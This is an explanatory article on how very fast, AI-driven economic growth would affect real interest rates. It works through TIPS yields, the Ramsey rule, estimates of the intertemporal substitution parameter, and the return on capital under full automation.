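# Real interest rates under transformative economic growth

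## Real interest rates and what counts as very fast growth

The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. Someone who lends 100 dollars for a year at 5 per cent, while prices rise by 3 per cent, gets back 105 dollars that buy what 101.94 dollars bought a year earlier. The real return is 1.94 per cent, or roughly 5 minus 3. In standard growth theory, the real interest rate over long periods is higher when consumption grows faster, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer savers more. This relationship has drawn new attention since some researchers began to argue that artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today.

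On 2 December 2026 the US government's inflation-linked bonds paid a real yield of 2.91 per cent over ten years and 3.28 per cent over thirty (Federal Reserve, *Selected Interest Rates*, 2026). Both are high by recent standards. The average yield on such bonds with more than ten years to run was −0.31 per cent in 2021 and 2.45 per cent in 2025 (FRED, *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*, 2026). The all-time high for the ten-year yield was 4.41 per cent, in January 2000, according to the German financial site Aktiencheck (*US-Anleihen*, 2026). In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put growth of 30 per cent a year into the standard formula and got a real rate of 31 per cent, about seven times that record.

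The gap could arise because investors give little weight to growth of that kind within the next thirty years, or because the formula leaves out something that keeps safe rates low even when growth is very high.

### Reading a real rate off a bond

The yields above come from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), which the US Treasury has sold since 1997. The Treasury adjusts the principal of a TIPS in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted amount, whereas an ordinary bond pays a fixed number of dollars.

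Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) describes the August 2026 auction of an inflation-protected Treasury bond that was first sold in February and pays interest of 2.375 per cent a year. By the end of August the inflation adjustment stood at 1.03055, so 10,000 dollars of face value meant 10,305.50 dollars of principal. Buyers paid 88.317 cents for each dollar of that principal, about 9,100 dollars in all before accrued interest (own arithmetic). A buyer who holds the bond to maturity earns 2.973 per cent a year on top of inflation, whatever inflation turns out to be. In February the same bond sold at a real yield of 2.473 per cent. The rise of half a percentage point lowered the price by roughly a tenth, which shows how sensitive long bonds are to a change of view about the distant future.

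Before TIPS existed, researchers had to estimate the real rate by subtracting a guess at future inflation from an ordinary bond's yield, and the guess could be badly off. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023, when a simple extrapolation of past price rises gave inflation of 3.7 per cent over the coming year while professional forecasters expected 2.7 per cent, a difference of one percentage point in the estimated real rate.

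TIPS yields have flaws too. They include a term premium, the extra yield investors ask for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries, which pushes their yields up, and holders have some protection if prices fall over the bond's life, which pushes yields down. Chow and colleagues judge the distortions "plausibly not too large". They hardly matter when distinguishing 3 per cent from 31, but they matter a good deal when interpreting a move of a few tenths of a point.

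### Several rates that go by the same name

"The interest rate" can mean different things in this debate. From here on, it means the safe real rate, the rate a TIPS holder earns, unless stated otherwise.

The return on capital is what an extra unit of productive equipment earns after wear and tear. Suppose a workshop buys a machine for 10,000 dollars. The machine adds 1,200 dollars a year to the workshop's income after wages and materials, and loses 500 dollars in value through use. The return is 700 dollars, or 7 per cent. If safe bonds pay 3 per cent, the remaining 4 points compensate the owner for the risk that customers disappear or a better machine becomes available.

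In simple growth models without risk, the return on capital must equal the safe interest rate, since nobody would hold the asset that paid less. Trammell and Korinek (2023) use this condition in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models. With risk, the two rates can move in opposite directions. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. In the same model, the equity premium, the extra return that shareholders expect over the safe rate, widens from 6 per cent to more than 20. This is one model under one set of assumptions, but it shows that a boom in earnings from machines need not raise the yield on government bonds.

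Central bankers care most about the neutral rate, usually written r*. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, define it as the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Nobody can observe it, so economists infer it from surveys, statistical models of output and inflation, or bond prices, and their estimates differ. Many US estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In October 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that the consultancy Yardeni Research put the neutral policy rate at 4.25 to 4.50 per cent before subtracting inflation. Subtracting the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent inflation target gives a neutral real rate of 2.25 to 2.50 per cent.

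Real interest rates also depend on maturity. In another report titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), Aktiencheck subtracted September's inflation of 3.7 per cent from a policy rate of 4.00 per cent to get a short-term real rate of about 0.3 per cent, when ten-year TIPS yielded 2.89 per cent. The ten-year rate is roughly the average of the short-term real rates that investors expect over the bond's life, plus a term premium. If they expected 2 per cent for five years and 3 per cent for the next five, and required a premium of 0.4 percentage points, the ten-year yield would be 2.9 per cent.

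A long-term yield also averages over years, which obscures when high rates would occur. If investors were certain that the real rate would be 31 per cent in one year of the coming decade and 2.91 per cent in the other nine, the ten-year yield would be about 5.4 per cent (own arithmetic, with compounding). That is well above any TIPS yield on record but far below 31 per cent.

A forward rate isolates the later part of a bond's life, which the yield averages together with the earlier part. On 2 December the five-year real yield was 2.72 per cent and the ten-year yield was 2.91. At those rates a dollar grows to 1.144 dollars in five years and 1.332 dollars in ten. The ratio of the two, 1.165, implies a rate of 3.10 per cent a year over the second five years. The same calculation with the ten- and thirty-year yields gives about 3.5 per cent for the twenty years from the end of 2036. Both figures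 are approximate, because the published yields are for bonds that pay interest along the way, and both still include the term premium. The second figure is the more relevant one for growth that takes off in the 2040s.

### Why decades differ from business cycles

Over the long run, fast growth means high interest rates. This can sound backwards because news reports usually describe a short-run effect, in which the central bank raises rates and the economy slows.

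When the Federal Reserve raises its policy rate by one point, the real rate rises because prices and wages adjust slowly. If they all adjusted immediately, inflation would also rise by one point and the real rate would not change. Households respond to the higher real rate by cutting their spending at once, and consumption then recovers from a lower level. Chow and colleagues stress that the damage comes from a real rate above the neutral rate, which is the real rate that would hold if prices were flexible. A real rate of 4 per cent is tight money if the neutral rate is 1 per cent and easy money if it is 6 per cent.

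After some years, prices and wages adjust and the central bank has less influence over the real rate. The rate then depends mainly on how much people want to save and how much firms and governments want to borrow. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, economists attribute the long decline in real rates before the pandemic to slower productivity growth, aging populations, cheaper capital goods, and large precautionary savings flowing out of emerging economies. Monetary policy has little to do with any of these. Forces that may now push real rates up include heavy government borrowing and investment in AI.

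A researcher who compares short-term rates with growth from one quarter to the next may well find that high rates go with low growth, and learn nothing about how an economy growing at 30 per cent would behave. The relevant comparison is between long-term yields and growth over the same long period.

Even long-term yields contain cyclical noise. According to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), the ten-year TIPS yield averaged 2.04 per cent in May 2026 and 2.64 per cent in September, a rise too fast for population ageing to explain.

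### How fast is very fast?

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, supplied the benchmark that most of this literature uses. Davidson called growth "explosive" when gross world product, the total output of all countries, rises by more than 30 per cent in a year. On the estimates he used, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900, so 30 per cent would be another tenfold increase.

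Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightened the definition by requiring output to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any previous year. If a war cut world output from 100 to 70 and rebuilding raised it to 95 a year later, that year's 36 per cent growth would not count.

Doubling times make the rates easier to compare. An economy growing at rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

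| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | Output per person in the richest economies since 1900 (Davidson) |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | Close to the 11% in the asset-pricing model described above |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 | Extreme scenario for 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Threshold for explosive growth (Davidson) |

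The 15 per cent row comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper gives no probability for this scenario. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

The scale has no natural upper limit above 30 per cent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth of 30 per cent and beyond is possible, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Two doublings a year would be 300 per cent growth.

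Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy that doubled in its first year, tripled in its second and quadrupled in its third would be 24 times its original size after three years. A curve that fits world output over the past twelve thousand years reaches infinity by 2047 when extended forward, and Davidson counts such infinities among the objections to models of this type. If growth kept accelerating, there would be no single long-run real rate, because the real rate would be higher each year than the year before.

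Some standard growth models produce these speeds once machines can do all the work. Today the number of workers limits how many machines can be used, but fully automated machines could build more machines without that limit. In the review by Trammell and Korinek, this process alone gives rapid growth at a steady rate, and growth accelerates if the machines also keep improving.

The benchmark is for growth in total world output, while the standard formula for interest rates uses growth in consumption per person. If output grew by 30 per cent and population by 1 per cent, output per person would grow by 28.7 per cent. Consumption per person would grow more slowly still while people invested a rising share of output in new machines.

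### What an extra dollar is worth

Growth should affect interest rates because extra spending adds less to people's well-being when they already spend more. For a household that spends 40,000 dollars a year, another 1,000 dollars might pay for a car repair or a visit to the dentist. If the same household spent 400,000 dollars a year, the extra 1,000 might pay for a slightly better hotel. Marginal utility is the well-being that one more unit of consumption brings, and economists normally assume that it falls as consumption rises.

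How quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises is an empirical question. A common and convenient assumption is that it is inversely proportional to spending, so a household that spends twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. At 2 per cent annual growth, the household's spending reaches about 48,800 dollars after ten years, and an extra dollar is then worth 82 per cent as much as it is now. At 30 per cent growth, spending reaches about 551,000 dollars and an extra dollar is worth 7 per cent as much.

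A ten-year TIPS at 2.91 per cent turns one dollar today into 1.33 dollars of the same purchasing power in ten years. If this household expects 2 per cent growth, it needs at least 1.22 dollars back, because an extra dollar will be worth less to it when it is richer. The bond is then a fair deal, leaving aside any impatience. If the household expects 30 per cent growth, it needs 13.79 dollars, and it would do better to borrow as much as it can than to lend at 2.91 per cent. But if every household expects the same boom, they cannot all borrow from one another, so the real rate has to rise until people are again willing to hold the existing bonds.

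## The Ramsey rule: how expected growth raises the interest rate

We can see how far the real rate has to rise when everyone expects a boom by looking at a household that spends c₀ this year and expects to spend c₁ next year. It could spend one unit less this year, lend that unit at the real rate r, and spend 1 + r units more next year.

Spending less costs the household u′(c₀), the marginal utility of this year's consumption. Each of the 1 + r units that come back adds u′(c₁). Most people also give somewhat less weight to well-being that comes later, so economists divide next year's gain by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the rate of time preference. If the gain is larger than the cost, the household should lend more. Each further unit it lends makes this year's consumption scarcer and next year's more plentiful, so the advantage shrinks. If the gain is smaller than the cost, the household should borrow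 instead. It has no reason to do either when

u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ).

This condition is the Euler equation. It holds for any household that can borrow and lend freely at the rate r and knows what it will consume next year. To bring growth in, economists have to say how marginal utility depends on consumption, and they usually assume u′(c) = c^(−θ). The smoothing parameter θ is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. The 40,000-dollar example above assumed θ = 1. With θ = 2, a household that spends twice as much gets only a quarter as much from an extra dollar. If consumption grows at rate g, so that c₁ = (1 + g) × c₀, the Euler equation becomes

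1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ

and, for small rates, approximately

r = ρ + θg.

The approximate version is the Ramsey rule. *Ramsey Rule with Progressive Utility in Long Term Yield Curves Modeling* (El Karoui, Hillairet and Mrad, 2018) credits it to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who in 1928 asked how much of its income a nation should save. David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans built the condition into growth theory in the 1960s, and most models of long-run growth still include it. The symbols vary between papers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used σ for θ in a blog post, and σ for 1/θ in the paper that grew out of it.

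*The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle* (Weil, 1989) describes an economy in which only the interest rate can adjust to expected growth. People live on fruit from a fixed number of trees, and the fruit spoils within the year, so nobody can eat part of next year's larger harvest early. In an economy with machines, people can move consumption between years by building more or fewer of them, so growth and the interest rate are determined together and depend partly on the return on capital.

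Chow and colleagues give a version of the rule in which people live for two periods and a new generation is born in each. With θ = 1, the rate equals ρ + g plus a term that depends on capital's share of income and on population growth, so another percentage point of growth still adds a percentage point to the rate. Markets will also price in a coming boom when ordinary consumers are short-sighted, as long as investors in financial markets are not.

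### From 2 per cent growth to 30

The table uses the exact formula with ρ at 1 per cent a year. The linear approximation is in brackets (own arithmetic).

| Consumption growth | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% (2) | 3.0% (3) | 5.1% (5) |
| 10% | 5.9% (6) | 11.1% (11) | 22.2% (21) |
| 30% | 15.2% (16) | 31.3% (31) | 70.7% (61) |

The middle column shows the calibration behind the 31 per cent real rate that Chow and colleagues report. They set θ = 1 and ρ = 1 per cent. With these values, growth of 1 per cent gives a real rate of 2 per cent, not far from rates in advanced economies in 2023, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. In the blog post, they add that the calculation assumes everybody knows the growth rate for certain. Uncertainty about growth can lower the safe rate, and a risk of extinction can raise it.

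At 2 per cent growth the linear rule is almost exact. At 30 per cent growth with θ = 2 it is almost ten points too low, because it uses 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 in place of (1.3)² = 1.69. The error is serious when θ is large. With θ = 10 and the same growth, the linear rule gives 301 per cent and the exact formula gives 1,292 per cent. For θ below 1 the linear rule is slightly too high. The gap comes from compounding once a year, and the linear rule is exact if all the rates compound continuously. Growth of 30 per cent a year is 26.2 per cent compounded continuously, and the linear rule then gives 53.5 per cent for θ = 2, which is equivalent to 70.7 per cent a year.

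Even the lowest figure in the bottom row, 15.2 per cent, is more than three times the record ten-year TIPS yield. Within this formula, explosive growth would therefore raise rates whichever θ is chosen, and the choice affects only whether they would go to 15 per cent or to several times that.

### Estimating θ

Economists infer θ from how people respond to interest rates, because they can't read it directly from market prices. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a household plans for its consumption to grow about one point faster if θ is 1, but only a tenth of a point faster if θ is 10. This response, 1/θ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. According to Chow and colleagues, economists usually set it between 0.2 and 2, which puts θ between 0.5 and 5.

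Most researchers have estimated the elasticity by comparing consumption growth with interest rates over time. This is a weak test, since a recession changes both at once and makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and concluded that researchers discard negative and insignificant results too often, which raises the average by about 0.5. After he corrected for this, the average from national data was zero. An elasticity of zero would mean an infinite θ and an infinite interest rate at any positive growth, which is implausible and suggests that national consumption data are a poor guide to θ.

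Best, Cloyne and colleagues (2018; journal version 2020) found a much cleaner test in British mortgages, described in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches*. British banks raise the interest rate in steps when a loan passes 60, 70, 75, 80 or 85 per cent of the value of the house, and the higher rate applies to the whole loan. Suppose the owner of a 200,000-pound house wants to borrow 154,000 pounds, or 77 per cent. If the rate rises by a quarter of a point at 75 per cent, borrowing 4,000 pounds less saves 385 pounds a year on top of the ordinary interest on the 4,000. That is an extra return of nearly 10 per cent a year for consuming less today (own arithmetic). The number of people who borrow less to get the lower rate shows how willing people are to shift consumption over time.

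The study used more than 550,000 loans that homeowners refinanced between late 2008 and 2014. These people had already chosen their houses, so they only had to decide how much to borrow. Loans piled up just below the thresholds, at five times the density otherwise expected, and the average borrower cut the loan by nearly 2 per cent of the value of the house to avoid a quarter-point rise in the interest rate. But this response was far smaller than in a simulation with θ = 1, where borrowers jump down past several thresholds to get cheaper loans, and nobody borrows more than 70 per cent of the value of the house except exactly at a threshold. The elasticity that fits the real borrowers' behaviour is about 0.1, so θ is about 10.

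Some borrowers may stay above a threshold because they don't know about it. To measure this, Best and colleagues counted the loans so close above a threshold that no attentive borrower would choose them, and found about 30 per cent of the expected number still there. The estimate of 0.1 already corrects for such borrowers. Under the extreme assumption that everyone who stayed above a threshold was inattentive, the elasticity rises to about 0.3, which still makes θ more than 3. They also replaced their two-period model with a lifecycle model that includes uncertain incomes, and the estimate hardly changed.

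I would not apply θ = 10 directly to government bonds, and I see no reason to in either the size of the incentive or the people involved.

The homeowners were reacting to quarter-point steps over a few years, whereas pension funds, banks and wealthy savers hold much of the bond market. Other methods also give much lower values of θ. Best and colleagues mention Gruber (2013), who used differences in taxes on capital income and found an elasticity of about 2, and they put Havranek's corrected estimates at 0.3 to 0.4. The table converts these numbers into interest rates, again with ρ at 1 per cent (own arithmetic).

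| Evidence or assumption | Elasticity | θ | Rate at 2% growth | Rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income taxes (Gruber) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 15% |
| Calibration of Chow and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 3.0% | 31% |
| Corrected estimates (Havranek) | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2.5 to 3.3 | 6.1 to 7.9% | 95 to 142% |
| British mortgages (Best and colleagues) | 0.1 | 10 | 23% | 1,292% |

Most of this evidence puts θ above the value that gives 31 per cent. The column for 2 per cent growth shows why economists hesitate to use values that high.

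### The risk-free rate puzzle

With θ = 10, the formula gives a safe real rate of 23 per cent in an ordinary year. Weil's model gave a safe rate of 20 to 25 per cent when he set the elasticity at 0.1 and assumed moderate risk aversion. But in the United States between 1889 and 1978, the period he studied, the safe rate averaged 0.75 per cent while consumption per person grew by about 1.8 per cent a year. Weil called this gap the risk-free rate puzzle. If people dislike uneven consumption so much, they should be eager to borrow against their higher future income, and safe rates should be far higher than they are.

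A smaller θ only partly helps. With θ = 1, Weil's model still gave about 4 per cent. To get 0.75 per cent from the formula with no impatience (ρ = 0), θ would have to be about 0.4. To get the same rate with θ = 10, ρ would have to be about minus 16 per cent, meaning that people care much more about next year than about this one (own arithmetic). Weil dismissed a negative rate of time preference as "a computer's solution of the risk-free rate puzzle".

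With θ = 1, ρ = 1 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 3.0 per cent, close to the ten-year TIPS yield of 2.91 per cent on 2 December. But one observed rate cannot determine both θ and ρ. Each row below reproduces the 2.91 per cent yield at 2 per cent growth, and the rates implied at 30 per cent growth differ widely (own arithmetic, ignoring the term premium).

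| θ | ρ needed to match 2.91% | Rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 31% |
| 2 | −1.1% | 67% |
| 3 | −3.0% | 113% |

The negative values of ρ may reflect something the formula omits that lowers safe rates, such as saving against the risk of losing a job, rather than a preference for the future. If that effect stays the same size when growth accelerates, it hardly matters at 30 per cent growth. With θ = 3, it takes about 4 points off the rate at 2 per cent growth, and about 9 points off a rate of 122 per cent at 30 per cent growth. Chow and colleagues describe a benchmark model by the economist Iván Werning in which people cannot insure their own incomes, which lowers the real rate without changing how much it rises with growth. The conclusion would be different if the effect grew with the boom, for instance because nobody knew who would still have an income.

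With the values of θ that household studies favour, the formula's prediction of the safe rate is already off by several percentage points in normal times, and nobody knows whether the error would stay small under much faster growth. The puzzle therefore does not show that the 31 per cent is too high.

### Risk and time as separate tastes

Macroeconomists and finance economists often choose different values of θ because they are trying to explain different facts. Macroeconomists want a growth model to produce a believable interest rate, and values around 1 or 2 do that reasonably well. Finance economists want to explain why shares pay so much more than bonds. In 1985 Mehra and Prescott showed that the extra return on US shares was about ten times larger than standard models could explain as a reward for risk.

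It is hard to explain both the safe rate and the extra return on shares with the usual utility function because it has only one parameter. If marginal utility is c^(−θ), then θ measures both how much a household dislikes a foreseen rise in consumption from 30,000 dollars this year to 70,000 next year and how much it dislikes a coin toss between the two amounts. In Weil's calculations, explaining the extra return on shares requires a θ of around 20, which implies a safe rate of at least 15 per cent. A low θ gives a sensible safe rate but almost no extra return on shares.

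Recursive preferences, which Weil and, separately, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in the 1980s, break the link. The household values its prospects in two steps. It first asks what sure level of future well-being would be as good as the uncertain one it faces. Call this CE, for certainty equivalent. Risk aversion, γ, determines how far CE lies below the average outcome. The household then combines CE with this year's consumption:

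V = [c^(1−θ) + CE^(1−θ) / (1 + ρ)]^(1/(1−θ)).

Here θ governs only the trade-off between now and later. (The formula needs a slightly different form when θ is 1.) If γ equals θ, the household behaves as it does under the usual utility function.

This helps with shares, since γ can be high while θ stays low. It helps much less with how growth affects the safe rate. Without uncertainty, CE equals next year's well-being, γ drops out, and the exact formula is still (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ. Chow and colleagues cite Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2023), who find that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution also determines how the real rate responds to growth in the general case.

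A model's good fit to data from normal times reveals little about interest rates under much faster growth, as Weil's results illustrate. He matched the historical record almost perfectly, with a safe rate of 0.85 per cent and a premium on shares of 5.72 per cent, by setting γ at 45 and θ at 10. If average growth in that model rose to 30 per cent and the fluctuations around it kept the same proportions, the safe rate would be over 1,000 per cent (own arithmetic). With θ = 0.5 and γ = 10, he got a safe rate of 2.17 per cent but a premium of only 1 per cent, and 30 per cent growth would raise that safe rate to about 16 per cent.

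A γ of 45 also has little support. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova gathered 1,021 estimates of risk aversion in *People Are Less Risk-Averse Than Economists Think*, from 92 studies that separate it from the willingness to shift consumption over time. After they corrected for publication bias, the mean was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Modellers typically assumed higher values than researchers had estimated. Weil suspected that the explanation was instead risks to individual incomes that people cannot insure. Those risks make a safe claim on the future more valuable and lower its yield. The model with 11 per cent growth and a near-zero safe rate, which Marginal Revolution reported, also drops the assumption that all households are alike.

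### Consumption a thousand times today's

At 2 per cent growth, consumption takes about 350 years to rise a thousandfold. At 30 per cent it takes 26 years, less than the life of a thirty-year bond. Over Weil's ninety years of US data, consumption rose roughly fivefold (own arithmetic). A constant θ is a convenient assumption that fits a narrow range of consumption levels, and 30 per cent growth would push consumption outside that range within a decade.

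Suppose θ stays constant while a household's spending rises from 40,000 dollars a year to 40 million. With θ = 1, an extra dollar becomes worth a thousandth of what it was worth before, and with θ = 2 a millionth. If θ = 2, the step from 40,000 to 80,000 dollars brings half of all the well-being that any increase in spending could bring. If θ = 10, it brings 99.8 per cent, so the household would gain almost nothing by going from 80,000 dollars to 40 million. Few people would accept that as a description of their own tastes, which is a reason to doubt that the value of θ from British mortgages holds for a household that has become several times richer.

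Alternatively, people may need a minimum to get by and gain well-being only from what they spend above it. If θ is 1 for spending above the minimum and the minimum is 36,000 dollars, a household that spends 40,000 behaves as if θ were 10, because a small cut removes a large part of its spending above the minimum. When consumption starts to grow by 30 per cent a year, the interest rate in the first year is about 300 per cent. Ten years later the household spends about 550,000 dollars, the minimum barely matters, and the rate is down to 33 per cent (own arithmetic, with ρ at 1 per cent). The mortgage estimate and the calibration of Chow and colleagues could then both be right, at different levels of consumption.

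If a minimum explained the high θ, poorer homeowners should have had a higher θ than richer ones, but the mortgage data don't show this. Best and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction, and the elasticity was between 0.02 and 0.15 in every group they studied. Still, the incomes of British mortgage holders differ by far less than a factor of a thousand.

θ could also rise with consumption, if people eventually run out of things they want, and rates would then climb as the boom went on. New products could work the other way by giving people reasons to keep spending, and if people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, a boom that lifts everyone need not lower the value of an extra dollar at all. El Karoui and colleagues think that no fixed utility function is flexible enough for horizons of 50 to 200 years. They replace it with one that changes as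 new information arrives, so that long-term yields depend on how tastes evolve as well as on growth.

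## The return on capital when machines can replace labour

At 30 per cent growth, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate anywhere from 15 per cent to more than 1,000 per cent, depending on θ, which measures how much savers dislike uneven consumption. Firms, on the other side of the market, borrow to buy machines and will pay interest up to what the machines earn. Those earnings depend on technology and on how many machines already exist, so economists can work them out without first settling the value of θ.

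### What a machine earns

A production function turns amounts of capital and labour into an amount of output. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = K^α × (BL)^(1−α),

where Y is output, K the stock of machines, buildings and software, L the number of workers and B their productivity. If the capital stock grows by 1 per cent, output grows by α per cent, so one more unit of capital adds αY/K to output. Competing firms will pay that much to use the unit. A fraction δ of it wears out each year, which leaves the owner with a net return of

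r = αY/K − δ.

Under competition α is also capital's share of national income, about a third today.

The return is low when capital is plentiful relative to output, and growth affects how plentiful it is. If an economy puts a share s of its output into new capital, the stock rises by sY − δK each year. In steady growth, capital and output grow at the same rate g, so sY − δK = gK, and

K/Y = s / (g + δ).

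Take s at 25 per cent and δ at 5 per cent. At 2 per cent growth the capital stock equals 3.6 years of output. At 30 per cent growth it equals only 0.71 years, because firms bought their older machines when the economy was a fraction of its present size. Putting K/Y into the formula for the return gives

r = α(g + δ)/s − δ,

which is 4.3 per cent at 2 per cent growth and about 42 per cent at 30 per cent growth. The table shows how much depends on the investment share (own arithmetic, with α at one third and δ at 5 per cent).

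| Growth | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3% | −0.3% | −2.7% |
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| 15% | 22% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 42% | 18% | 6.7% |

The return takes years to reach these long-run values. Suppose growth jumps from 2 to 30 per cent because workers become more productive each year, while the investment share stays at 25 per cent. The economy starts with capital worth 3.6 years of output, and output then grows faster than capital. The return is 6.9 per cent after one year, 20 per cent after five and 35 per cent after ten (own arithmetic).

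More investment would lower the return. In a 2024 newspaper column, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that AI would push real rates up for several decades, because chips, data centres and power plants need a lot of money and saving would not keep pace. He thought that AI able to do human work in general could add 5 per cent of GDP or more to US investment. Raising s by that much in the formula, from 25 to 30 per cent, lowers the return at 30 per cent growth from 42 to 34 per cent, so capital would still be scarce at that growth rate even with a very large investment boom.

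The Ramsey rule and the return formula are compatible. For a given growth rate, the Ramsey rule determines r, and the return formula then gives the investment share this requires. With θ = 1 and ρ = 1 per cent, r is 31 per cent and the investment share is 32 per cent. With θ = 2, r is 71 per cent and the investment share is 15 per cent. An investment share of 25 per cent corresponds to a θ of about 1.3 (own arithmetic).

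### A floor that needs no theory of saving

Nobody can invest more than the whole of world output, so s cannot exceed 1. The return on capital must therefore satisfy

r ≥ α(g + δ) − δ.

With α at one third and growth at 30 per cent, this gives a minimum return of about 6.7 per cent, even if all output is invested and none is consumed. The argument makes no assumption about impatience or θ. The minimum is above the highest ten-year TIPS yield on record, 4.41 per cent. If investment is at most half of output, the minimum return is 18 per cent.

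For government bonds, though, a 6.7 per cent floor on the return on capital implies only a weak floor. Risky capital pays several points more than safe bonds, and subtracting a premium of 4.5 points leaves 2.2 per cent, less than TIPS pay now. The floor on the return on capital is much higher if automation raises α, capital's share of income. It is 12.5 per cent when α is one half, 28 per cent when α is 0.95, and equal to the growth rate when α is 1.

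The derivation assumes a closed economy. A single country can buy machines abroad on credit and invest more than it produces. If it invested 150 per cent of its output, its floor would be 2.8 per cent. A boom in one country would therefore draw in capital from the rest of the world, lowering returns in that country and raising them elsewhere. The world as a whole cannot borrow, so the floor applies to growth in gross world product.

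It also assumes competition. Firms with market power charge more than cost, and part of what would have gone to capital and labour becomes profit. With a markup of 20 per cent over cost, capital receives α/1.2 of output instead of α, and the floor falls to 4.7 per cent.

The assumption that matters most is that machines and consumer goods keep the same relative price. Computers have become much cheaper relative to haircuts, and an owner of computers loses money each year as a result. If machines lose a fraction π of their price each year relative to consumer goods, then, with growth measured in consumer goods, the return is approximately

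r = α(g + δ + π)/s − δ − π.

With s at 1, α at one third and π at 10 per cent, the return is zero, so the floor disappears. But at an investment share of 25 per cent, the same fall in machine prices raises the return slightly, from 42 to 45 per cent, because the capital stock loses value faster and capital stays scarcer (own arithmetic).

### When capital alone can produce everything

Up to this point workers still matter, and each additional machine adds less to output unless the workers become more productive. Once machines can do all the work, output becomes

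Y = AK,

where A is the output of one unit of capital in a year. The return is A − δ however many machines there are, and no amount of saving will lower it. Technology now sets r. The Ramsey rule, turned around, then gives the growth rate:

g = (r − ρ)/θ.

If each unit of capital produces 0.35 units of output a year and 5 per cent of capital wears out annually, the net return is 30 per cent. With ρ at 1 per cent, growth is 29 per cent at θ = 1 and 14.5 per cent at θ = 2 under continuous compounding, or 28.7 and 13.5 per cent under annual compounding. Each growth rate requires an investment share of (g + δ)/A (own arithmetic).

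| θ | Growth | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 97% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 56% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 42% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 23% |

The rate of return is 30 per cent in every row. If people dislike uneven consumption as much as the British mortgage borrowers did, the economy grows at about 3 per cent and invests roughly what economies invest today. Interest rates could therefore be extremely high without explosive growth, if people chose not to save much more than they do now. At θ = 0.5 the formula gives 58 per cent growth, which is impossible because the stock of machines can grow by at most 30 per cent a year, even if people reinvest everything. Households would then always prefer to postpone consumption by another year, so the model has no solution.

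Fast growth with ordinary saving requires far more productive machines. If 25 per cent of output were invested, growth of 30 per cent a year would require A to be 1.4, which means a machine would produce its own value in less than nine months. The net return on capital would be 135 per cent a year.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated how an economy might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a frontier that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce. They set A at 0.5, depreciation at 10 per cent, θ at 2 and ρ at 4 per cent.

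In their business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year and output grows at about 2 per cent. Machines can do everything after 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario, and after five in the aggressive scenario. Long-run growth is then (50 − 10 − 4)/2 = 18 per cent a year. The return on capital rises from about 6 per cent at the start to 40 per cent, and people invest 56 per cent of output (own arithmetic from their parameters). The 40 per cent follows from the choice of A. Korinek and Suh chose the starting capital stock and degree of automation to match today's labour share, but they also assumed that a unit of capital does as much of any automated task as a unit of labour. This is a normalisation, and there are no present-day data on what machines would produce in a fully automated economy.

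Neither AGI scenario meets Davidson's 30 per cent standard for explosive growth, because θ is 2. With θ = 1 and the other parameters unchanged, growth would be 36 per cent, and 92 per cent of output would go into new capital.

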